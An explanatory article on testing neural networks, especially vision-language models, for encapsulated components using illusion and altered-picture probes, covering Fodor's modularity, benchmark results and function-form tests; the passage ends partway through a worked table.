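# Using targeted inputs to find encapsulated components in neural networks

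## What an encapsulated component is, and why inputs might reveal one

An artificial neural network is a function built from many small numerical steps. An input, such as an image or a passage of text turned into numbers, passes through a series of layers of units. A unit is one number that the network computes, such as the output of a single artificial neuron. The network multiplies the values of earlier units by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple rule to the sum. The values of the units on a given input are called activations. Training sets the weights by repeatedly making small changes that improve the network's outputs on many examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations still change from one input to the next.

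A neural network uses one set of weights for every task. The weights that help a language model add two numbers are in the same matrices as the weights that help it translate French, and the usual design doesn't reserve a region for either task.

A trained network gives the same predictable answer to some inputs whatever else they contain, much as a visual illusion persists even when the viewer knows it is an illusion. One possible explanation is that part of the network is encapsulated, meaning that it computes a result from its own inputs and nothing the rest of the network represents can alter that result. If so, well-chosen inputs might reveal such parts from the network's answers alone. There is no standard procedure for doing this. The ideas behind it come from cognitive science, theory and interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers have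 tested several of these ideas separately, but the links between them are supported only by argument.

### Three meanings of "module"

The usual word for a part of this sort is "module", and it covers three different claims. In the structural sense, a module is a group of units with strong connections to one another and weak connections to everything else. In a second sense, a module is a specialised component, one that matters for one kind of task and little for others. In the third, it is an encapsulated component, whose result depends only on its own inputs and on information stored inside it. ("Component" here means any set of units, weights or directions in activation space that someone proposes as one working part; a direction is a particular pattern of values across many units.)

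Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, put a number on the structural sense. They treated a trained network as a graph, with neurons as points and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link, and had an algorithm divide the graph into twelve groups. They then scored the division with a quantity called the normalised cut:

n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(X₁₂, rest) / vol(X₁₂)

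W(X, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group X, and vol(X) adds up the strength of all the links attached to each of its members. Every ratio lies between 0 and 1, so twelve groups with no links between them would score 0 and the worst division would score 12. Small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. Since a few large weights can produce apparent clusters by chance, the team also compared each network with 50 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, were often more clusterable than all 50. Large image classifiers were reliably more clusterable than 99 of 100 shuffled copies, but several smaller convolutional networks were no more clusterable than theirs.

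It is unclear how much of this depends on how modularity is measured. Other modularity researchers report that the team found no modularity beyond chance when it reran the experiments with a different measure. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured the share of squared weight that falls inside clusters. In an ordinary image classifier split into two clusters, the share was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

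A network can be cleanly clustered without having specialised parts. Golechha and colleagues trained networks with an added reward for separable clusters, but the clusters were no more specialised than those of ordinary networks. In the image classifiers, clusters specialised in particular labels with or without the reward. In a language model fine-tuned on chemistry, hardly any cluster specialised in either condition. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, accepts that clusters do little to help us understand a network unless they do something identifiable. He tested groups of neurons for importance (how much the network's performance depends on them) and coherence (how consistently the neurons in a group respond to the same features), and found that many groups passed but some did not.

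Specialisation and encapsulation are also separate properties. A component might matter only for arithmetic and still be influenced by everything in the prompt. Another might be closed to outside information yet feed dozens of tasks, as an edge detector in an image plausibly would. A group with no incoming links would necessarily be closed, but a group with weak links might not be, because a small weight can carry a decisive signal.

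Some writing on AI safety uses a weaker notion, emergent modularity, which deliberately leaves out encapsulation. It means that a single network develops parts during training that correspond to particular functions. The notion's appeal is practical, because if some part of a network were responsible for deception, one might remove it by setting its weights to zero. Specialisation would be enough for this. Encapsulation is a stronger claim about where information can go, and it needs a different kind of evidence.

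### Fodor's account

The idea of a closed part comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, whose book *The Modularity of Mind* appeared in 1983. Fodor argued that the systems behind perception and language are modular, while those behind reasoning and belief are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists his nine marks of a module:

- domain specificity: it handles a narrow range of subject matter
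- mandatory operation: the right stimulus sets it going, whatever the person wants
- limited central accessibility: the rest of the mind cannot inspect its intermediate steps
- fast processing
- informational encapsulation
- shallow outputs: the results are cheap to compute and fairly general in content
- fixed neural architecture
- characteristic patterns of breakdown
- a characteristic pace and order of development

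To count as modular, a system needs most of these features to an appreciable degree, but some matter more than others. Fodor calls encapsulation "the essence of their modularity", on a page cited in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision* (Müller, 2005).

An encapsulated system can use only its inputs and the information it stores itself when it processes those inputs. Fodor's example is a parser, the system that works out the structure of a heard sentence. It can use the sounds and its own stored grammar, but nothing else the listener knows. Inaccessibility, by contrast, limits what flows out of a system. The listener gets the meaning of the sentence but not the many intermediate representations that led to it.

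The definition requires a system's inputs to be fixed in advance, because every system would be encapsulated if everything it draws on while running counted as an input. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions this in a parenthesis, but it is a serious problem for networks. A person's knowledge that two lines are equal is stored in memory, separate from the image on the retina, whereas a warning to a language model arrives in the same text as the problem it is about. Anyone who proposes an encapsulated component in such a model therefore has to say which part of the text is the component's own input and which part is outside information.

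Several of Fodor's nine marks are not useful for a neural network. Speed can't distinguish components when every input goes through the same fixed sequence of layers. Innateness, which Fodor inferred from the pace of development, can't be a criterion when training has set all the weights. Domain specificity and selective breakdown still apply, but they show that a component is specialised, not that it is encapsulated. The remaining marks are encapsulation itself and the related mark of inaccessibility.

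### The Müller-Lyer illusion as an argument

Fodor's favourite evidence was a drawing that Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published in 1889. It shows two lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. The line whose fins spread outwards looks longer than the line whose fins fold back over it like arrowheads. The lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them or learned a theory of why the illusion arises. Fodor reasoned that if the viewer's knowledge that the lines are equal could reach the visual system, it would correct what the viewer sees, so that knowledge evidently does not reach the visual system.

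The argument is suggestive, but Fodor did not think it settled the matter. Müller points out that, a few pages after citing the illusions, Fodor wrote that he had so far given no arguments for modular perception "except some impressionistic ones".

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called a system cognitively impenetrable if beliefs and desires cannot directly influence it. An encapsulated system must be impenetrable, but an impenetrable system need not be encapsulated, because other kinds of information may still influence it. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a mouth say "ga" while a recording plays "ba" hear "da". What they see affects their speech perception, even if their beliefs do not. One could plausibly reply that hearing and lip-reading belong to one larger encapsulated system, but this reply also shows how easy it is to redraw a system's boundary after the fact. Similarly, a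 neural network's answer that resists instructions might still change in response to some other kind of information.

Conversely, an answer that changes in response to contrary information is only weak evidence against encapsulation. In one experiment, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was further away than people who had thrown a light one, as if effort had changed what they saw. When other researchers told participants to report only how far away the target looked, the effect vanished, which suggests that effort had changed people's judgement but not their perception. Someone viewing the Müller-Lyer illusion can likewise report both that the lines look unequal and that they are equal, but a network often gives only one answer. If a later stage corrects the result of an encapsulated component, that answer will be right and will show no trace of the component.

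### The inference, stated as premises

Carried over to a trained network, Fodor's argument needs four premises:

1. A probe input, which someone has built to trigger one suspected component, gives a predictable answer, and a control input that resembles it but lacks the triggering feature does not.
2. The answer persists. It survives instructions, warnings and true information that count against it.
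3. It persists because the contrary information cannot affect the units that compute it.
4. Those units form one component, which an investigator can tell apart from the rest of the network.

Therefore an encapsulated component produced the answer.

Experiments with crafted inputs test premises 1 and 2 without access to the network's internals. The argument is most vulnerable at premise 3. The warning may have had no effect anywhere in the network, in which case its failure to change this answer is not evidence of a closed part. Or it may have reached the relevant units but had too little effect to change the answer, because training gave the habitual answer far more weight. Fodor could rule out the first possibility for human viewers because they can state the measured lengths. A comparable check on a network would be to show that the same warning changes its answer to another question.

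Whether inputs and outputs alone could ever establish premise 3 is a theoretical question, but researchers can test the premise inside the network by activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run. Ablation, which removes a component's contribution, can provide evidence about premise 4, as can comparing the units that two tasks share. Superposition, the spreading of many computations over the same units, threatens premise 4 more than the other premises.

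### Closed in the moment, open to training

McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, objected that the illusion, Fodor's showcase example, varies with upbringing. They relied on a study from the 1960s in which Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits showed the illusion to people in seventeen societies and measured how much longer the shorter-looking line had to be before the two lines seemed equal. Adults in Evanston, Illinois, needed it to be 19 percent longer, while San hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari needed only 1 percent. The scores of children aged five to eleven correlated with those of adults in the same society (0.81), so whatever caused the differences had most of its effect early, and it seemed to stop by about the age of twenty.

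The objection depends on the difference between two kinds of penetrability. A system is synchronically penetrable if new knowledge or experience changes its results within seconds or so, and diachronically penetrable if the change takes weeks or years. McCauley and Henrich claimed only diachronic penetrability, and only for the young. They said explicitly that nothing in the data shows knowledge immediately reducing the illusion.

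Segall's data now look unreliable. Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, found that Segall's team had excluded large numbers of participants, in some groups more than half, and that including everyone would have brought the Zulu sample closer to the Western ones. They also collected evidence that the illusion doesn't depend on a particular upbringing. Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the one that looks longer to people. Nine Indian children, blind from early infancy because of cataracts, all showed the illusion on every version of the figure within days of surgery on one eye. Researchers who compared city dwellers in Britain and the United States with Namibian villagers have since reported large differences on other illusions, so the wider dispute continues, but the case that culture creates the Müller-Lyer illusion is weak.

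The distinction between fast and slow openness does not depend on that case. People who wear lenses that turn the world upside down see more or less normally after a couple of weeks, and Fodor conceded that this was slow penetration of vision. He conceded the same about language, since children raised among Norwegian speakers end up speaking Norwegian.

A network separates processing from learning more sharply than a person does, because its weights stay fixed while it processes an input and change only during training. Training can entirely determine how a component behaves, and further training can reshape it, even if the component is closed to everything in the prompt. A fair test of persistence therefore puts the contrary information in the input and leaves the weights alone. If retraining removes a persistent answer, that is not evidence that the component was open before. A component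 found in one version of a model may also be missing from the next.

Retraining could also remove the answer in more than one way. Amir and Pitt (2026), in *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?*, distinguish cultures that favour one mental process but leave the alternatives intact from cultures that permanently remove the unused alternatives. Further training might likewise destroy a component, or it might leave the component intact and adjust later layers to discount its result. The network's answers could be identical in both cases, so an investigator would have to examine the units to tell which had happened.

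## Designing probe inputs and testing whether the answer persists

Most research on illusion-like answers in networks uses vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in words. Such a model usually has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into activations, followed by a language model, which processes those activations together with the text. Illusions suit these models because psychologists have spent more than a century working out which features of a drawing cause which error. But the best-known figures also appear in textbooks and on web pages next to their explanations, so a model could give the illusion answer, or the correct one, without comparing any lines. Much of the design work goes into distinguishing answers based on the picture from answers recalled from training text.

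### Building the inputs

In the Müller-Lyer drawing, the suspected trigger is the fins at the ends of the lines. An investigator can build probe and control inputs from the drawing in six steps, each of which rules out a different explanation of the answer.

1. Vary the trigger by degrees, with short, medium and long fins. If the fins cause the answer, the effect should grow with them. A fixed habit of answering "top" would stay the same at every length.
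2. Reverse the trigger by swapping the fins, so that the other line ought to look longer. A preference for one position or one word can't follow the swap.
3. Remove the trigger and keep the rest of the layout. If the model still answers that one line looks longer, it is responding to the general shape of the figure and not to the fins.
4. Add a real difference by making one line 10 percent longer. Without fins, a correct answer shows that the model can compare lengths at all. With fins, a correct answer excludes a memorised "they are equal".
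5. Redraw everything in new colours, sizes and positions. This excludes an answer that training attached to one particular picture, though not recognition of the type of figure.
6. Repeat the whole set under instructions of increasing strength, from a neutral question up to a statement of the truth. This excludes a default answer that the model drops as soon as the prompt gives it a reason to. The same instructions have to change some answers on the control inputs, because otherwise the model may be ignoring instructions altogether.

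Swapping or removing the fins leaves the lines equal, so the correct answer stays the same, but making the lines different lengths changes the correct answer. Studies of persistence differ in which of these changes they make, so they have found two quite different kinds of persistent answer.

### Twenty-five illusions under eight instructions

Watanabe (2026) drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions for *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* and showed them to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Eleven of the illusions are geometric. The others concern lightness, colour, illusory edges, depth and apparent motion in still pictures. Each illusion has a normal version, a reversed version and a control that leaves out the elements that cause the illusion, such as the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion. Watanabe drew every version four times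 with different colours, sizes and positions. For eleven illusions, two of the four controls contain a real difference of 10 percent.

The instructions form a ladder of eight rungs, numbered −1 to 6. Rung −1 makes a false claim, for example that the bottom line is slightly longer when the fins make the top one look longer, and then asks which line looks longer. Rung 0 only asks which line looks longer. Rung 1 adds a warning not to be fooled by appearances. Rung 2 asks instead which line is actually longer. Rungs 3, 4 and 5 tell the model that the figure is an illusion, then that it is an illusion of length, then what it is called. Rung 6 states that the lines are the same length and still asks which looks longer. The models received every picture at every rung in three wordings, 16 times each, with "thinking" (written reasoning before the answer) switched off and on. This produced 115,200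 answers for each of the four settings, or 460,800 in all.

The share of illusion answers is a poor measure by itself, because a model may favour the word "top" or may recognise the figure. Watanabe used two other measures. For the 13 illusions that compare two sides, the measure is

D = n(illusion side) / [n(illusion side) + n(other side)]

counted over the normal and reversed pictures together. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to normal drawings in which the fins favour the top line: 60 "top", 10 "bottom" and 30 "same". On the reversed drawings, where the fins favour the bottom line, it gives 55 "bottom", 15 "top" and 30 "same". Then 115 answers name the illusion side and 25 the other side, and D = 115/140, or about 0.82. A model that always answers "top" names the illusion side 100 times on the normal drawings and never on the reversed ones, so its D is 100/200 = 0.5. "Same" answers drop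 out, which means that a model could have a high D while hardly ever naming a side. Watanabe therefore required at least 10 percent side answers before counting an effect.

The other 12 illusions call for a yes or no, such as whether a still pattern seems to move. Reversing them gives another form of the illusion with the same expected answer, so the comparison has to be with the controls:

Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed pictures − share of the same answer on controls

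If a model answers "yes, it moves" to 180 of 200 illusion pictures and 10 of 100 controls, Δ is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. If it gives that answer to 196 of the 200 illusion pictures and 98 of the 100 controls, Δ is 0 because both shares are 98 percent. Watanabe called an effect stimulus-driven when the 95 percent confidence interval for D lay entirely above 0.5 or the interval for Δ lay entirely above 0.

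| Setting | Illusion answers when asked for the physical fact | Illusion answers after being told the truth | Mean D after being told the truth | Stimulus-driven effects after being told the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 0.55 | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 0.77 | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 0.81 | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 0.85 | 16 of 25 |

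Illusion answers nearly vanished when the question was about the physical fact and came back when it was about appearance. Telling the models that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, what it was called or what the truth was did not reduce them. Only the warning at rung 1 had some effect, mostly with thinking on. The "even so" in rung 6 encourages answers other than "same", so the raw shares after the models were told the truth are probably too high. This doesn't affect D, which depends only on which side the model named. On the Müller-Lyer drawing, Sonnet's D was 1.00 both before and after it was told the truth. Haiku without thinking scored 0.47 and 0.41, so its answers did not follow the fins.

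Some illusions did not work as probes. With the Jastrow figure (two identical arcs, one of which looks longer) and the vertical-horizontal figure, the models' answers showed no reliable direction in any setting after they were told the truth. For five other figures, the models gave the illusion answer even to control pictures that don't produce the illusion in people. They reported movement in 94 to 100 percent of answers about controls for two motion illusions, the Ouchi pattern and the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, and just as often reported a spiral in a Fraser figure without the twist that creates one. They reported a triangle in 90 to 100 percent of answers about a Kanizsa figure whose notched discs faced the wrong way to suggest one. In an earlier check, summaries of the models' reasoning named the illusion and its typical answer before the models answered.

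The rotating-snakes figure, in which coloured rings seem to turn, was the fifth, but only for Haiku. Both models reported rotation in at least 92 percent of answers about the control. Sonnet with thinking also named the direction that the order of light and dark predicts, with a D of 0.99 at the neutral question, while Haiku named the same direction whatever the order. So recognition of a figure and sensitivity to its details can both contribute to the same answer, and an experiment without the reversed version would not have shown this difference between the models.

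The false statement at rung −1 tests whether the model takes any notice of the prompt. On control pictures, where the lines really are equal, Sonnet mostly went along with the falsehood: only 16 percent of its side answers named the other side. On the illusion pictures, between 81 and 87 percent of side answers named the illusion side, against the statement. Sonnet therefore doesn't ignore such statements in general, and the illusion picture outweighs or blocks this one. (Haiku without thinking tended to contradict the statement on controls too, perhaps because it read "even so" as a hint, so its result means little.)

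Two features of the design limit what these results show. First, at rung 6, the true statement that the lines are equal doesn't contradict the answer that the top one looks longer, and a person would report both. The  statement therefore tests persistence only if "looks" refers to something inside the model that the statement might have changed. Second, at rung 2, "same" is both the correct answer to which line is actually longer and the answer textbooks give for the figure. The model almost never gave the illusion answer at rung 2, but Watanabe put real differences only into control pictures, so the model could have been comparing the lines or recalling the textbook answer.

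### Answers that outlast a change in the picture

Tests on illusion pictures altered to make the lines truly unequal showed that recall was a serious possibility. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models. They built 870 pictures from 27 illusions in which the correct answer is the familiar one, usually "same". They then altered each picture at ten strengths until the correct answer was the opposite, and made matched controls of both kinds without the inducing elements.

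Every picture came with two opposite questions, such as "Are the lines the same length?" and "Are the lines different in length?". The team scored the pairs of answers in three ways:

- polarity-flip consistency (PFC): the share of pairs in which the two answers are opposites, as they should be
- polarity-flip accuracy (PFA): the share in which both answers are correct
- template fixation index (TFI): the share in which the model gives the same word to both questions, which equals 1 − PFC

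A model might see ten pictures of unequal lines and answer two questions about each, "same?" and "different?". If it answers "yes" and then "no" for six pictures, gives the correct pair for three, and answers "no" twice for the last, PFC is 0.9, PFA is 0.3 and TFI is 0.1. The difference between PFC and PFA, 0.6, is the share of pairs that are coherent but wrong. These scores distinguish a model that can't handle the wording from one that handles it but gets the picture wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, gave the same word to both questions in 47 percent of pairs, so its accuracy is weak evidence about its vision. OpenAI's GPT-5 was consistent in 92 percent of pairs and correct in 61 percent.

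GPT-5 got 91.72 percent of the familiar illusions right and 4.45 percent of the altered ones. Without the inducing elements, its accuracy fell much less, from 96.55 to 52.24 percent. Sun and colleagues express the comparison as a ratio:

R = |accuracy on originals − accuracy on altered pictures| / (|the same difference for controls| + 0.001)

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. For GPT-5, R is 0.8727/0.4441, or 1.97, so the model lost about twice as much accuracy from the change when the drawing looked like a famous illusion. Claude Opus 4.1 had an R of 1.01. Its accuracy fell from about 68 to 28 percent on the illusions and from 89 to 49 percent on the controls, so the illusion setting added almost nothing to the loss.

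Low values of R are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.13 because it already got most of the original illusions wrong, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.23 because its accuracy was about the same on the original pictures (46 percent) and the altered ones (51 percent). The accuracies are more informative than the ratio, which doesn't distinguish these cases. Sun and colleagues concluded that models persist in the same answer for different reasons: memory overrides the picture in GPT-5, memory and vision compete in Claude Opus 4.1, and vision is weak in the Qwen2.5 models.

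The results on the graded pictures partly support the diagnosis for GPT-5. Its accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0 and 5 percent at every strength of change, while Claude Opus 4.1's varied between 22 and 40 percent. But GPT-5's accuracy on the altered controls fell from 70 to 25 percent as the change grew stronger. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bigger change is easier to see, so the curves are weaker evidence than the totals.

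The model here keeps reporting that unequal lines are equal, because the drawing resembles one in which they were. This is the reverse of the result in Watanabe's study, where a model keeps reporting that equal lines look unequal. Only Watanabe's result resembles a human illusion. The model here is more like a person who is so sure they recognize the trick that they no longer look at the lines.

The same thing happens with pictures that aren't illusions. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to familiar things, such as a fifth leg on a puma, a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo or a missing piece on a chessboard, and asked five leading models of the time to count. All five answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their mean accuracy was 17.05 percent, and they gave the expected but wrong answer 75.70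 percent of the time. One of the seven kinds of task raises the mean accuracy because it consists of yes-or-no questions about illusions, on which guessing earns 50 percent. The mean of the other six is about 11 percent.

Telling the models to look again made almost no difference. Instructing them to answer only from what is visible raised mean accuracy by 1.87 points, and asking them to double-check raised it by 2.70. No model gained more than 4.3 points from either instruction, so these answers are very persistent by the definition used here.

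More recent models do better on a similar test but show the same pattern. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) used 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal and an altered version of the same subject, and kept most of the counts small so that counting would be easy. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.6 percent on the normal pictures and 49.5 percent on the altered ones. People scored 98.9 and 97.5 percent. The models' score on altered pictures is higher than Vo's 17 percent partly because these questions had four options, so guessing would earn 25 percent. Of the models' errors, 77 percent were the usual number for that subject. The models were much more likely to give that number when the picture lacked a part (about 65 percent of answers) than when it had an extra one (22 to 36 percent). Warning them that some pictures had been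 altered and telling them to count only what they saw raised accuracy by 4.3 points.

### Prompts that weaken the answer

Stronger prompts have sometimes had a much larger effect, which counts against persistence. Sun and colleagues tried a long instruction to set aside prior knowledge, weigh "equal" and "not equal" against the visible evidence and then choose. On illusions of size, this instruction removed GPT-5's memorised answer, "same", which had seemed fixed. Accuracy on altered pictures rose from 1.98 to 65.95 percent, close to the 65.37 percent it reached on altered controls under the same instruction.

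The instruction also lowered GPT-5's accuracy on the original illusions, in which the targets really are equal, from 98.35 to 14.05 percent. Sun and colleagues describe this as switching between two modes, recall and visual analysis. With the inducing elements removed, GPT-5 still judged equal targets to be equal 100 percent of the time under the same instruction, so the prompt had not simply made it answer "different" more often. It judged equal targets unequal only when the inducing elements surrounded them, as we would expect if those elements distorted the comparison and memory had been hiding the distortion. But the prompt might instead lead the model to suspect a trick whenever it recognises a famous figure. The data can't distinguish these explanations because the questions did not ask which target looked larger, but a reversed version scored with D could.

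Hints about the particular picture also work better than general advice. Vo and colleagues showed two models a normal and an extra-legged animal with correct labels, added that someone had verified the labels, and finally hinted that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.52 to 60.81 percent. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, rose only from 0.18 to 8.30 percent, but the share of its answers that gave the usual number of legs fell from 97.25 to 13.04 percent. Most of its answers were still wrong, but they were no longer the expected answer. Persistence has to be measured on the specific answer that the probe triggers, because a model can stay wrong for other reasons.

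Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) report another large improvement in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, which describes their entry in a competition on illusion questions. The competition's pictures include both original and altered figures. The method raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 62.75 to 98.41 percent on a small hand-checked sample and reached 90.48 percent on the full set of 630 pictures. (The sample has 63 pictures, but the comparison scores on it are all multiples of 1/51, so the 62.75 and 98.41 percent may not come from the same images.) But most of the method changes the picture. For example, when circles are surrounded by other circles, the software cuts out the two targets, flips one half of the image and lays it over the other, so that any difference in size shows up as a ring. This removes the trigger,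 as a control input does, so a correct answer afterwards is no evidence that the original answer would have changed with the trigger still present.

Methods that changed only the text or the number of attempts gained much less. Four worked examples in the prompt added 4 points, step-by-step reasoning added 6, and reasoning combined with a vote over five attempts added 10. For most Müller-Lyer and similar length illusions, however, a tailored prompt did about as well as image processing, so the team dropped the processing. But that prompt instructs the model to answer "not equal" only if the difference is dramatic. Such an instruction can raise the score by moving the threshold for an answer, without changing how the model compares the lines.

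General advice to look carefully changes how often models give the expected answer by only a few points, while specific or lengthy instructions can eliminate that answer in some models. An investigator who tries one mild warning and finds no effect has therefore learned very little. The result includes how strong an instruction was tried without changing the answer.

### Four other reasons for an answer to persist

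An answer can persist under every instruction without coming from an encapsulated component. The simplest alternative explanation is that the network loses the relevant information before it reaches the later layers. If the vision encoder discards the fifth leg, a warning can't restore it, and the language model can only guess the usual number. Controls with a real difference partly test for this loss. Sonnet and Haiku with thinking found the larger side in at least 99 percent of Watanabe's controls with a 10 percent difference, so they had not lost the lengths and shades in question.

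Researchers with access to the network can check more directly. Vo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's activations, to tell four-legged from five-legged animals in LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model. The probe was right 95.26 percent of the time on the output of the vision encoder and 89.08 percent of the time on the last layer of the language model. The full model answered at chance and gave "four" for 99.43 percent of the five-legged animals. The information was still present in the last layer but did not determine the answer. However, a probe can read information that the network never uses. The model was also right only 65.52 percent of the time when it had to tell four plain rectangles from five, so poor counting explains part of its failure.

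Another check is to retrain one part of the network at a time. In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this using deliberately hard pictures, including distorted characters and words hidden in landscapes. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 scored close to zero on them. Retraining only the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised its accuracy on hidden words from 0 to 86.7 percent. Retraining only the language model left it at 0, and giving other models three solved examples hardly helped. Information loss therefore likely explains these failures. The retrained encoder did poorly on pictures in other styles, though, so it may have learned the test material rather than how to preserve fine detail in general. Information loss remains a good explanation for these hard pictures and for weak models, but a poor one for the leg counts or Watanabe's main results.

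A strong learned expectation is the best explanation of the leg counts. If so, wrong answers should cluster on the usual number, as they do, and the effect should weaken when the subject is harder to recognise. Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds from the pictures, in some cases cropping an animal to its legs. Accuracy rose from 17.05 to 38.14 percent, and answers giving the usual number fell from 75.70 to 35.12 percent. Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything except the parts to be counted and gained only 4.3 points, perhaps because a single sharp leg is enough to identify a bird. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the picture, not the wording, triggers the expectation.

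The expectation can also come from the input itself. Vo and colleagues drew previously unpublished grids in which the number of marks in every cell but one followed a rule. When asked about the exception, the models gave the number that fit the rule in 43 percent of answers.

An encapsulated component may use information of its own, which could include the usual number of legs, so an answer that follows expectation is compatible with encapsulation. As contrary information gets stronger, the answer should change gradually if the network weighs the expectation against everything else, whereas a closed component should be unaffected at any strength. The results with hints look more like weighing. The share of expected answers from o4-mini fell from 97 percent with no help to 81 percent with labelled examples, 78 percent with verified ones and 13 percent with the explicit hint. A later stage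 that corrects a closed component could produce a similar series, so these results are only an indication of weighing, but they don't support the idea that the count itself is closed to the prompt.

In a transformer, the usual design for language models, attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part. Alzahrani and colleagues found that two open models gave 20 to 35 percent more attention to the relevant region of the picture when they counted correctly than when they were wrong. The evidence in the picture was available to the models to some extent, but they underused it. Artificially increasing attention to that region improved accuracy by an average of only 3.3 points across 14 models, even with the best of 12 settings chosen for each.

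Whether a model is just recognizing a famous figure is easier to test, because control inputs keep the figure's overall shape but lack the trigger. Recognition accounts for the Fraser, Kanizsa, Ouchi and Pinna-Brelstaff results, and for Haiku's answers to the rotating snakes. Recognition, at least in its simple form, doesn't account for the Müller-Lyer results, because the models correctly answered "same" on every control without fins, and Sonnet's answers changed with the position of the fins.

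A model might still have learned a rule as well as the figure's name and usual answer, since many descriptions of the illusion explain that the line with outward fins looks longer. A model that recognises the fins and applies this rule would score a D of 1.00, do well on the controls, answer "same" when asked for the physical fact and keep reporting the illusion after being told the truth, all without any distortion in how it compares lengths. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't distinguish this from an effect that resembles perception. It is the only one of the four alternatives that the illusion studies leave entirely open.

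Two further experiments, which neither Watanabe nor Sun and colleagues ran, would help test whether the model's answer comes from a remembered description of the illusion. The first is to invent an illusion, measure it in people, and show it to a model whose training ended before anyone described it. The second is to measure the size of the effect instead of its direction. Watanabe's drawing program can vary the length and angle of the fins, so an investigator could gradually lengthen the line that looks shorter until the model answers that the two look the same. Segall's team measured the illusion in people in much the same way. The rule that lines with outward fins look longer doesn't specify by how much, or how the amount changes with the angle. If the amount of lengthening needed rose and fell for the model as it does for people across many combinations of fins, a remembered description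 would be an unlikely source of the model's answers, but it would be a plausible one if that amount stayed constant or varied at random.

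## What input and output alone can show about internal structure

Whether a response persists despite warnings is only a rough guide to encapsulation, because a later stage can override an encapsulated component's output, and a strong habit can persist without encapsulation. An investigator who can only query a network can do somewhat better by working out what encapsulation implies about the function the network computes, then checking whether the outputs fit. Psychologists have used such tests to separate mental processes, and physicists have built them into software that searches for formulas. The mathematics below is secure, but no published study seems to have used these tests to look for encapsulated components in a language model, so their application there rests on argument.

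### Encapsulation as a property of a function

Let x be the part of the input that the suspected component processes, such as a picture or a sum. Let z be the context, meaning everything else in the input, including instructions and warnings. The network's output is f(x, z). If x affects the output only through an encapsulated component, the function has the form

f(x, z) = g(h(x), z)

where h(x) is the component's result and g stands for everything the network does with it. Context can change the use that g makes of the result, but it can't change the result itself, because h doesn't take z as an input. A shopkeeper may distrust a calculator and charge a different price, but the distrust doesn't alter the number on the display.

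Without a restriction on h, the claim is trivial, because every function has this form if h copies x and g is the whole network. The claim has content only when h is narrow, for example when it reduces a picture of a million pixels to one or a few numbers. Limiting how many numbers h returns isn't quite enough, because one number can encode several others in its digits. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.37 and 0.52 gives 0.3572. So h must also change smoothly with x, or the rest of the network must read h's output with limited precision.

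### Two tests that need no access to the units

Suppose that h is a single number and that, in some reference context, g gives a different output for each value of h. Two inputs that produce the same output in that context must then have the same h. In every other context the output depends on x only through h, so their outputs must also match there. The substitution test checks this, and a single pair of inputs whose outputs match in the reference context but differ in another refutes the proposed form.

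The gradient-rank test uses small changes instead of matched pairs. The gradient of f with respect to x lists how fast the output changes as each number in x changes. By the chain rule,

∇ₓf(x, z) = (∂g/∂h) · ∇h(x)

The last factor doesn't depend on the context z. So if h is a single number, changing the context at a fixed x can change the gradient's length or reverse it, but can't otherwise change its direction. If h consists of k numbers, each gradient is a weighted sum of those numbers' k gradients, so the gradients from all contexts span at most k dimensions. An investigator can count the independent directions without knowing h, by stacking the gradients as the rows of a matrix and computing its rank.

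Two small functions illustrate the tests. In the scaled sum, (x₁ + 2x₂)·z, the context z multiplies the finished sum. In the reweighted sum, x₁·z + 2x₂, z changes the weight of x₁ relative to x₂.

| | Scaled sum | Reweighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for (1, 1) and (3, 0) at z = 1 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Outputs for the same inputs at z = 2 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 6 |
| Gradient at z = 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
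| Gradient at z = 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Rank of the two gradients | 1 | 2 |

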